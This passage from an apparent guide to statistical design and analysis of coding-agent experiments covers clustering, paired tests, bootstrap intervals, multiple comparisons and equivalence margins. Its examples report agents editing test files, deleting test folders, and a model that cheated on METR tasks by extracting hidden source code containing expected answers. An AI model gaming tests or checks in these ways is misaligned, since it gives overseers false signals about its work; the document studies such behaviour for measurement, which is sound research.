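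The advantage is much smaller when two conditions share their tasks, because t² replaces b and is usually smaller. In the table above, moving from ten tasks with 20 repetitions to 200 tasks with one repetition lowers the standard error by only 25%. If the claim concerns only the chosen tasks and w is similar across them, precision depends only on the total number of runs, however they are split between tasks and repetitions.

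Mustahsan and colleagues summarise the variation as an intraclass correlation, b/(b + w), which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. On GAIA's hardest questions, the correlation was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, and they conclude that single runs of GPT-4o are essentially unreliable there. But their figures imply that GPT-4o's results varied less from run to run, with w only about 0.04 compared with 0.09 for GPT-5, because GPT-4o was wrong 93% of the time. Its correlation was still lower because its success rate also differed little between questions. The correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to how many runs a comparison needs, and the experimenter should use w and t² instead.

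Mustahsan and colleagues also found that the correlation settles after 8 to 16 repetitions on more structured tasks and at least 32 on complex reasoning. These numbers are for estimating the correlation, and a comparison of two conditions does not necessarily need 32 repetitions per task.

New tasks can be expensive, since someone has to find a suitable bug, build the container and check the grading. If preparing a task costs s and a single run costs r, the number of repetitions per condition that gives the lowest variance for the money is

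K = √[(w/t²) × (s/r)].

With w = 0.12 and t² = 0.01, the best number of repetitions is about five if preparing a repository takes as much of the budget as two runs, and about 15 if it takes as much as 20 runs. At least two repetitions are useful in any case, because with only one the experimenter can't separate the agent's randomness from real differences in the effect across repositories.

Adding tasks also helps less when they resemble one another. Nguyen simulated the acceptance rule on two panels, one of 72 tasks from 18 repositories and one of 200 tasks from 20. When a gain of 5.2 points was spread evenly, the rule accepted the better agent about 60% of the time on the first panel and 90% on the second. When the gain was confined to four repositories, those rates fell to 16% and 25%. The rule had several requirements besides statistical significance, so the drop is not purely an effect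 of sample size. Even so, 40 bugs from eight repositories may give less precise results than 40 independent tasks would.

### The best result of a small experiment

Small experiments miss real effects and also produce large apparent effects by chance, especially when the experimenter tries several versions and keeps the best. Nguyen tried three times to improve the small Gemma agent. In each attempt, several changed versions and the unchanged agent ran on the same 48 tasks, with two repetitions. Nguyen then tested the best version on new tasks.

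| Attempt | Changed versions tried | Lead of the best version on 48 tasks (points) | Gain on new tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | +6.2 | −0.35 |
| Second | 2 | +1.0 | −0.39 |
| Third | 2 | +5.2 | +4.10 |

The third version may be a real improvement, but its gain did not reach the significance level Nguyen had set in advance. If w was about 0.05 on the 48 tasks too, then with 96 runs per version Nguyen could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, even for a claim about those tasks alone. A 6-point lead by the best of five versions was therefore weak evidence. The small first stage was still a reasonable way to choose a candidate, because Nguyen did not treat it as a test.

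### Rare behaviours

Some behaviour matters even if it happens once in 1,000 runs. Suppose the experimenter also checks whether the agent deletes the test folder, and sees no case in the 200 runs under condition B. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 200 runs without a deletion are still compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a company that makes 100,000 runs a month would lose about 1,500 test folders a month. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no cases.

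The same limit applies to Hagar's finding that three OpenAI models never cited a misinformation article. Each model had 50 runs with each note, so its true citation rate with that note could still be as high as about 6%.

Repetitions on the same task add less information if the behaviour depends on the task. For example, the agent might delete the folder only when a project has an unusual build system, and then do so every time. Five runs on each of 40 repositories would then reveal no more than one run on each. The sample size is effectively 40, and such projects could make up about 7% of all repositories without any appearing in the sample. One run on each of 200 repositories is a much better way to detect rare behaviour of this kind.

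Comparing two rare rates takes still more runs. If the agent deletes the folder three times under A and never under B, the sentence may have prevented it, but even if the sentence had no effect, all three deletions would fall under A one time in eight. A split of six to none in either direction would be reasonably strong evidence, since it would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 1% under A and zero under B, the experimenter needs around 800 runs per condition for an 80% chance of seeing at least six deletions. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 runs per condition, assuming the runs are independent.

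Tasks that provoke the behaviour reduce these numbers. *ImpossibleBench* provoked cheating by giving agents tests they could not pass honestly. With such tasks, a few hundred runs can show whether an instruction reduces the behaviour when the temptation is strong, but not how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

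## How are the results of blocked runs analysed?

Suppose all 400 runs of the invented experiment are finished. In 25 of the 200 blocks both runs edited a test file, and in 125 neither did. In 32 blocks only the A run edited one, and in 18 only the B run did. So 57 of the 200 A runs (28.5%) and 43 of the 200 B runs (21.5%) edited a test file. The rate is 7 percentage points lower under B, which includes the sentence forbidding such edits. How much of that gap could be due to chance depends on what counts as one observation.

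### From blocks to tasks

The experimenter averages the paired differences (B minus A) within each repository, then averages the 40 results. This gives the estimated effect, here −0.07.

If blocks are missing, averaging all the differences at once would give a different result from averaging within each repository first. Suppose an outage leaves ten repositories with one block each and the other thirty with five. The ten are a quarter of the repositories but have only 6% of the remaining 160 blocks. Averaging within each repository first keeps their weight at a quarter, although an average based on a single block is very noisy.

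### Standard errors for repeated tasks

If the 200 blocks were independent observations, the standard error of the difference would be 3.5 points. The 95% interval would then be a fall of between 0.1 and 13.9 points, which just excludes zero.

But the five blocks on one repository share a bug and a set of tests. In one repository the tests may be so plainly wrong that the agent edits them whatever its instructions say, while in another the sentence may work every time. An experimenter would therefore learn less about the sentence's effect across repositories from a sixth block on the same repository than from a block on a new one.

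The usual remedy is to treat the task as the unit of analysis. Suppose the 40 repository averages have a standard deviation of 24 points. Dividing by √40 gives a standard error of 3.8 points, in line with the variance formula used for planning. Because the standard deviation comes from only 40 values, the interval extends 2.02 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. It runs from a fall of 14.7 points to a rise of 0.7, which includes zero. The narrower interval is about right for a claim about these 40 repositories, but too narrow for a claim about others.

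Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster, and standard errors that account for such groups are called clustered standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for clustered standard errors in language model evaluations, including one for comparing two models on the same questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, credits Miller with showing that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those that ignore clustering. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

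In the invented experiment, correcting for clustering raises the standard error of the difference by only about 8%. With clusters of equal size, the clustered error can be at most the naive error times the square root of the cluster size, a factor of 2.2 for five repetitions. Pairing also removes most of the variation that repetitions share, because a bug that leads the agent to edit tests does so under both conditions. The correction is larger for the rate under A alone. If the chance of an edit varies between repositories as much as the planning calculation assumed, the standard error of that rate rises from 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

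Treating the A runs and B runs as two unrelated groups, and also ignoring the clusters, would raise the standard error of the difference from 3.5 points to 4.3. Pairing reduces the standard error more when the two outcomes in a block are more strongly correlated, and here the correlation is 0.34. Miller recommends reporting this correlation along with the paired difference and its standard error.

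### Several tasks from one repository

Each task in the invented experiment comes from a different repository, but many benchmarks take several bugs from the same project. Such bugs tend to share a test framework, a coding style and a level of difficulty. Across the larger repositories in Nguyen's experiments, which had 10 to 24 tasks each, the unchanged agent's success rate ranged from 7% to 34%. If the 40 bugs came from eight repositories, a claim about new repositories would rest on eight clusters instead of 40.

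Weinberger and Hozez compared the cost of coding agents with and without compression tools, using 712 runs under each condition. The costs of repeated runs on the same task were correlated at 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the condition. The researchers calculated that the 712 runs gave about as much information as 38 to 45 independent tasks, so they averaged the block differences within each task and computed their intervals across tasks rather than runs.

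The correlation alone cannot explain such a low figure. The study had 103 tasks, and if each had contributed the same number of runs, correlations of this size would have left the equivalent of about 170 to 220 independent runs. Some tasks ran on more models and at more effort levels than others, which probably explains the rest. The figure also applies to the cost of single runs, which varies greatly between tasks, and not to the paired differences. It shows why runs shouldn't be counted as if they were independent, but other experimenters can't use it to convert their own run counts. By the same kind of calculation, the 200 blocks in the invented experiment are equivalent to about 170 independent ones.

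Weinberger and Hozez also recalculated their results, leaving out each of the seven repositories in turn. This check would show whether an effect came from a single project.

### Swapping the labels

The coin tosses that set the running order provide another way to judge the 7-point fall. If the sentence made no difference to any run, the agent in each slot would have done the same under either condition. In the 150 blocks where both runs had the same outcome, swapping the labels A and B changes nothing. In the other 50, one run edited a test and the other did not, so under this assumption the coin toss alone would have determined whether the edit counted against A or B.

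The number of edits that count against A therefore behaves like the number of heads in 50 fair tosses. The probability of 32 or more heads is 3.2%, and the probability of 18 or fewer is the same, so the exact sign test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.065. For outcomes that aren't yes or no, such as cost, a program can repeatedly swap the labels at random within each block, recalculate the average difference, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed one.

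The test does not require the blocks to be independent, because the coin tosses were independent. It requires that no run affect another. It tests the strict hypothesis that the sentence changed nothing in any run. If the sentence prevented edits in half the repositories and caused as many in the other half, that hypothesis would be false even though the average effect was zero. A small p-value would therefore be evidence that the sentence affected some of these runs, but the experimenter would still need the interval based on tasks to make a claim about other repositories.

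Nguyen swapped the labels for whole tasks instead of single blocks. For each task, the test either reverses the sign of the difference in the number of successes or leaves it alone, so it swaps all of a task's repetitions together. On the invented data, with the spread between repositories assumed above, the p-value is roughly 0.1. All these results suggest that the sentence may reduce test edits, but they do not establish that it does. The naive interval excluded zero only because it ignored the clusters and replaced whole-number counts with a smooth curve.

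The swaps must be ones that the original random draw could have produced. If the experimenter forced exactly 100 blocks to start with A, only relabellings that also have 100 such blocks count. If one toss assigned a batch of ten repositories, all ten swap together. A design with few tosses may be unable to produce a small p-value. In the version where the agent keeps its notes through all 40 repairs, there are only five blocks, so the tosses can come out in 32 ways, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, even if B wins every block.

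### Resampling the tasks

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. For the invented experiment, a program draws 40 repositories at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Each time it draws a repository, it includes all five of that repository's blocks. The program calculates the average difference, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

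With the spread assumed here, the interval would run from a rise of about 0.4 points to a fall of about 14.4 points. It is slightly narrower than the earlier one because this simple bootstrap does not correct for there being only 40 tasks. Resampling single blocks instead of whole repositories would repeat the mistake of treating blocks as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument*, which tests models on paraphrases of the same question, also resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

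Nabi and colleagues, who studied token caps, planned to use a regression model that gives each task its own baseline. They also planned a fallback, which combined a bootstrap over tasks with a test that shuffles labels within each task, and all the statistics they published came from this fallback. Because every condition ran on the same tasks with the same number of repetitions, they could estimate each effect by subtracting one condition's success rate from another's.

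A bootstrap becomes unreliable with few clusters. Nguyen had about 20 repositories and used a variant that reverses signs at random for whole repositories at a time, after simulating how often a decision rule based on it would make errors. The rule had a significance level of 2.5%. It wrongly accepted changes less than 2% of the time in the simulations mentioned earlier, but about 8% of the time when the simulated change had no average effect and harmed a fifth of the repositories.

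### Which runs may be left out?

The rule for broken runs should cover only failures that would have happened under either condition. The table shows how this applies to the invented experiment.

| What went wrong | Could the condition have contributed? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model service was down | Hardly, though longer runs are more exposed | Rerun or drop the whole block |
| Another program used up the machine's memory | Hardly | Rerun or drop the whole block |
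| The agent's own commands used up the memory | Yes | Keep the run and score the last saved files |
| A malformed tool call crashed the harness | Yes | Keep the run |
| The model refused the task or gave up | Yes | Keep the run |
| The run reached a ceiling | Yes | Keep the run and calculate how much the ceiling could matter |
| The scoring program crashed | Possibly | Repair it and rescore the saved files of all runs |

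After applying the rule, the experimenter should check how much the exclusions could change the result. Each A or B run with an unknown outcome can change the difference by at most half a point, so ten such runs leave a 5-point range of possible differences.

In Nguyen's experiment on differences between prompts, three breakdowns interrupted 24 of 4,644 jobs. In one, the operating system killed the model server because the machine ran out of memory. Nguyen reran each interrupted job once. In a preplanned check, Nguyen repeated the analysis with the interrupted jobs scored as failures and still detected no difference between the prompts. Rerunning single jobs separates them in time from the rest of their block, but so few were rerun that this hardly matters.

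Excluding failures of the agent itself can distort the results much more. An agent that gives up early costs little, so Weinberger and Hozez included failed repairs in their cost figures and also divided total cost by the number of successful runs.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) tried to measure its 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon three times, treating these runs differently each time.

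| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated raised the estimate sixfold and left no data for several informative long tasks. Discarding them is only neutral if the model would otherwise have succeeded as often in those runs as in the ones where it did not cheat, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Time horizons are unusually sensitive to how such runs are treated because they depend on a few long tasks, so a comparison of two conditions on the same tasks would normally change less.

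The same kind of bias can still arise in the invented experiment. Suppose the experimenter also wants to know whether the sentence affects the number of bugs fixed, and discards every run with a test edit as invalid. Suppose too that the agent fixes 120 of 200 bugs under each condition and edits tests only in runs where it fails to fix the bug. Discarding 57 failures under A leaves 120 successes in 143 runs, or 84%. Discarding 43 under B leaves 120 in 157, or 76%. The sentence would seem to make the agent worse at fixing bugs, although the agent fixed the same number under both conditions.

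### Many comparisons

Someone with 400 runs will want to make more than one comparison, such as whether the sentence being tested works better in Python projects than in others, or whether it changes the number of turns. If they make 20 independent comparisons and no real difference exists in any of them, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 64%.

Holm's method corrects for multiple comparisons. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Equivalently, one can raise the p-values and keep the threshold at 0.05. In Nguyen's comparison of four altered prompts with a reference, the smallest p-value was 0.11, which becomes 0.44 (0.11 × 4) after correction.

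Nabi and colleagues named one main comparison in advance, between announcing a token cap and adding a neutral sentence, and treated everything else as secondary or exploratory. In one secondary comparison, the announcement did better than a silent cap with no added sentence (p = 0.014). A simple correction for the four secondary comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.0125, so this difference would not be significant after correction.

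They also found, in an exploratory analysis of 18 tasks, that announcing the tightest cap seemed to raise success by 7.4 points. When they tested this on 136 other tasks, they estimated that it lowered success by 4.2 points.

Subgroup results need the same caution. Weinberger and Hozez divided their tasks into 23 families, so about one interval per compression tool would exclude zero by chance even if no tool affected cost. They label the family results exploratory and flag results from families with fewer than six tasks as unstable.

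### A rule frozen before the confirmation

Picking the best of several versions is also a form of multiple comparison. Nguyen's three attempts to improve a small agent, described earlier, each began with a small trial, or screen, to pick the best version. Nguyen later calculated that if five versions were all as good as the original, the best would still lead by 2.4 points on average. In 9% of such screens, it would lead by at least 6.2 points, the lead Nguyen observed with five versions.

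In the screen with five versions, all five beat the original, but this is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be, because they shared one set of baseline runs of the original. The baseline solved fewer tasks in that session than in either of the other two screens, and a baseline that does badly by chance increases every version's lead. An experimenter who compared five wordings of the sentence with one set of A runs would have the same problem.

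Nguyen therefore tested each winner once more, on new tasks and under a rule fixed before the runs. To pass, a version had to meet these conditions:

- an average gain of at least 3.45 points, equal to two of the 58 tasks on the public leaderboard of the competition the agent was for
- a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025, with repositories as the unit
- gains in at least three repositories, and a positive average whichever repository is left out
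- no more than 1.2 times the original agent's running time, and no increase in infrastructure errors

The rule for the earliest test also forbade a large loss in any single repository. No version passed. The changed prompt (−0.35 points) and the different way of editing files (−0.39) fell well short, while the additional sub-agent (+4.10) failed only the p-value condition, with p = 0.0405.

Nguyen was right to keep the verdict on the last version, which used sub-agents, at "not confirmed" rather than relax the threshold, and to ask for a further test on unused tasks. That version solved 118 of 512 runs, and the original solved 97. Chance variation between repeated runs is unlikely to explain the gap, which is 2.9 times the standard deviation of such variation. But three repositories with 27 of the 128 tasks supplied most of the net gain, so the improvement may not extend to other projects.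 Nguyen had also used the same 128 tasks to test the version with different file editing, and built the sub-agent version after seeing that result.

A frozen rule also rejects some real improvements. Nguyen estimated beforehand that the last test would detect a true gain of the required size only about half the time.

### "No difference detected" does not mean "equal"

The interval for the invented experiment includes zero, but also a fall of 14 points, which would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the sentence. The result therefore doesn't justify reporting either that the sentence works or that it "had no effect".

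To claim that two conditions are practically equal, the experimenter first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, then checks whether the interval rules out differences of that size in both directions. Nabi and colleagues fixed a margin of 10 points in advance. Their interval for the effect of announcing the cap, compared with a neutral sentence, was −6.2 to +0.7 points, which supports a claim of equivalence at that margin but would not at a margin of 5 points.

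An effect can be statistically detectable and still fall within the margin. At the tightest cap, the interval ran from −8.1 to −0.2 points. It excludes zero, so the announcement may do slight harm, but it also excludes a loss of 10 points. Whether that counts as "equal" depends on the margin, so the experimenter has to choose it before seeing the data. Choosing 10 points only after seeing the interval reach −8.1 would prove very little.

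Showing that two conditions are equivalent usually takes a large experiment. With the variances assumed for planning, if the sentence has no effect, an 80% chance of showing that any effect is smaller than 5 points requires about 200 repositories with five repetitions in each of the two conditions, or 2,000 runs.

### What to report

For the invented experiment, the main result fits in one sentence: with the prohibition, the rate of test edits was 7 points lower (95% interval from 0.7 points higher to 14.7 points lower, with tasks as the unit; exact sign test p = 0.065). A reader needs the following to judge it:

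- the numbers of repositories, tasks, blocks and runs, both planned and completed
- the rate under each condition, and the number of blocks in which both runs, only A, only B or neither had the outcome
- how the order was drawn, how the test swapped the labels, and which unit the interval is based on
- every run that was excluded, repeated or stopped by a ceiling, with its condition and the reason
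- all the comparisons made, with a note of which ones the experimenter planned in advance
- the margin behind any claim that two conditions are equal, and when the experimenter chose it
- the schedule, the outcome of every run and the analysis code
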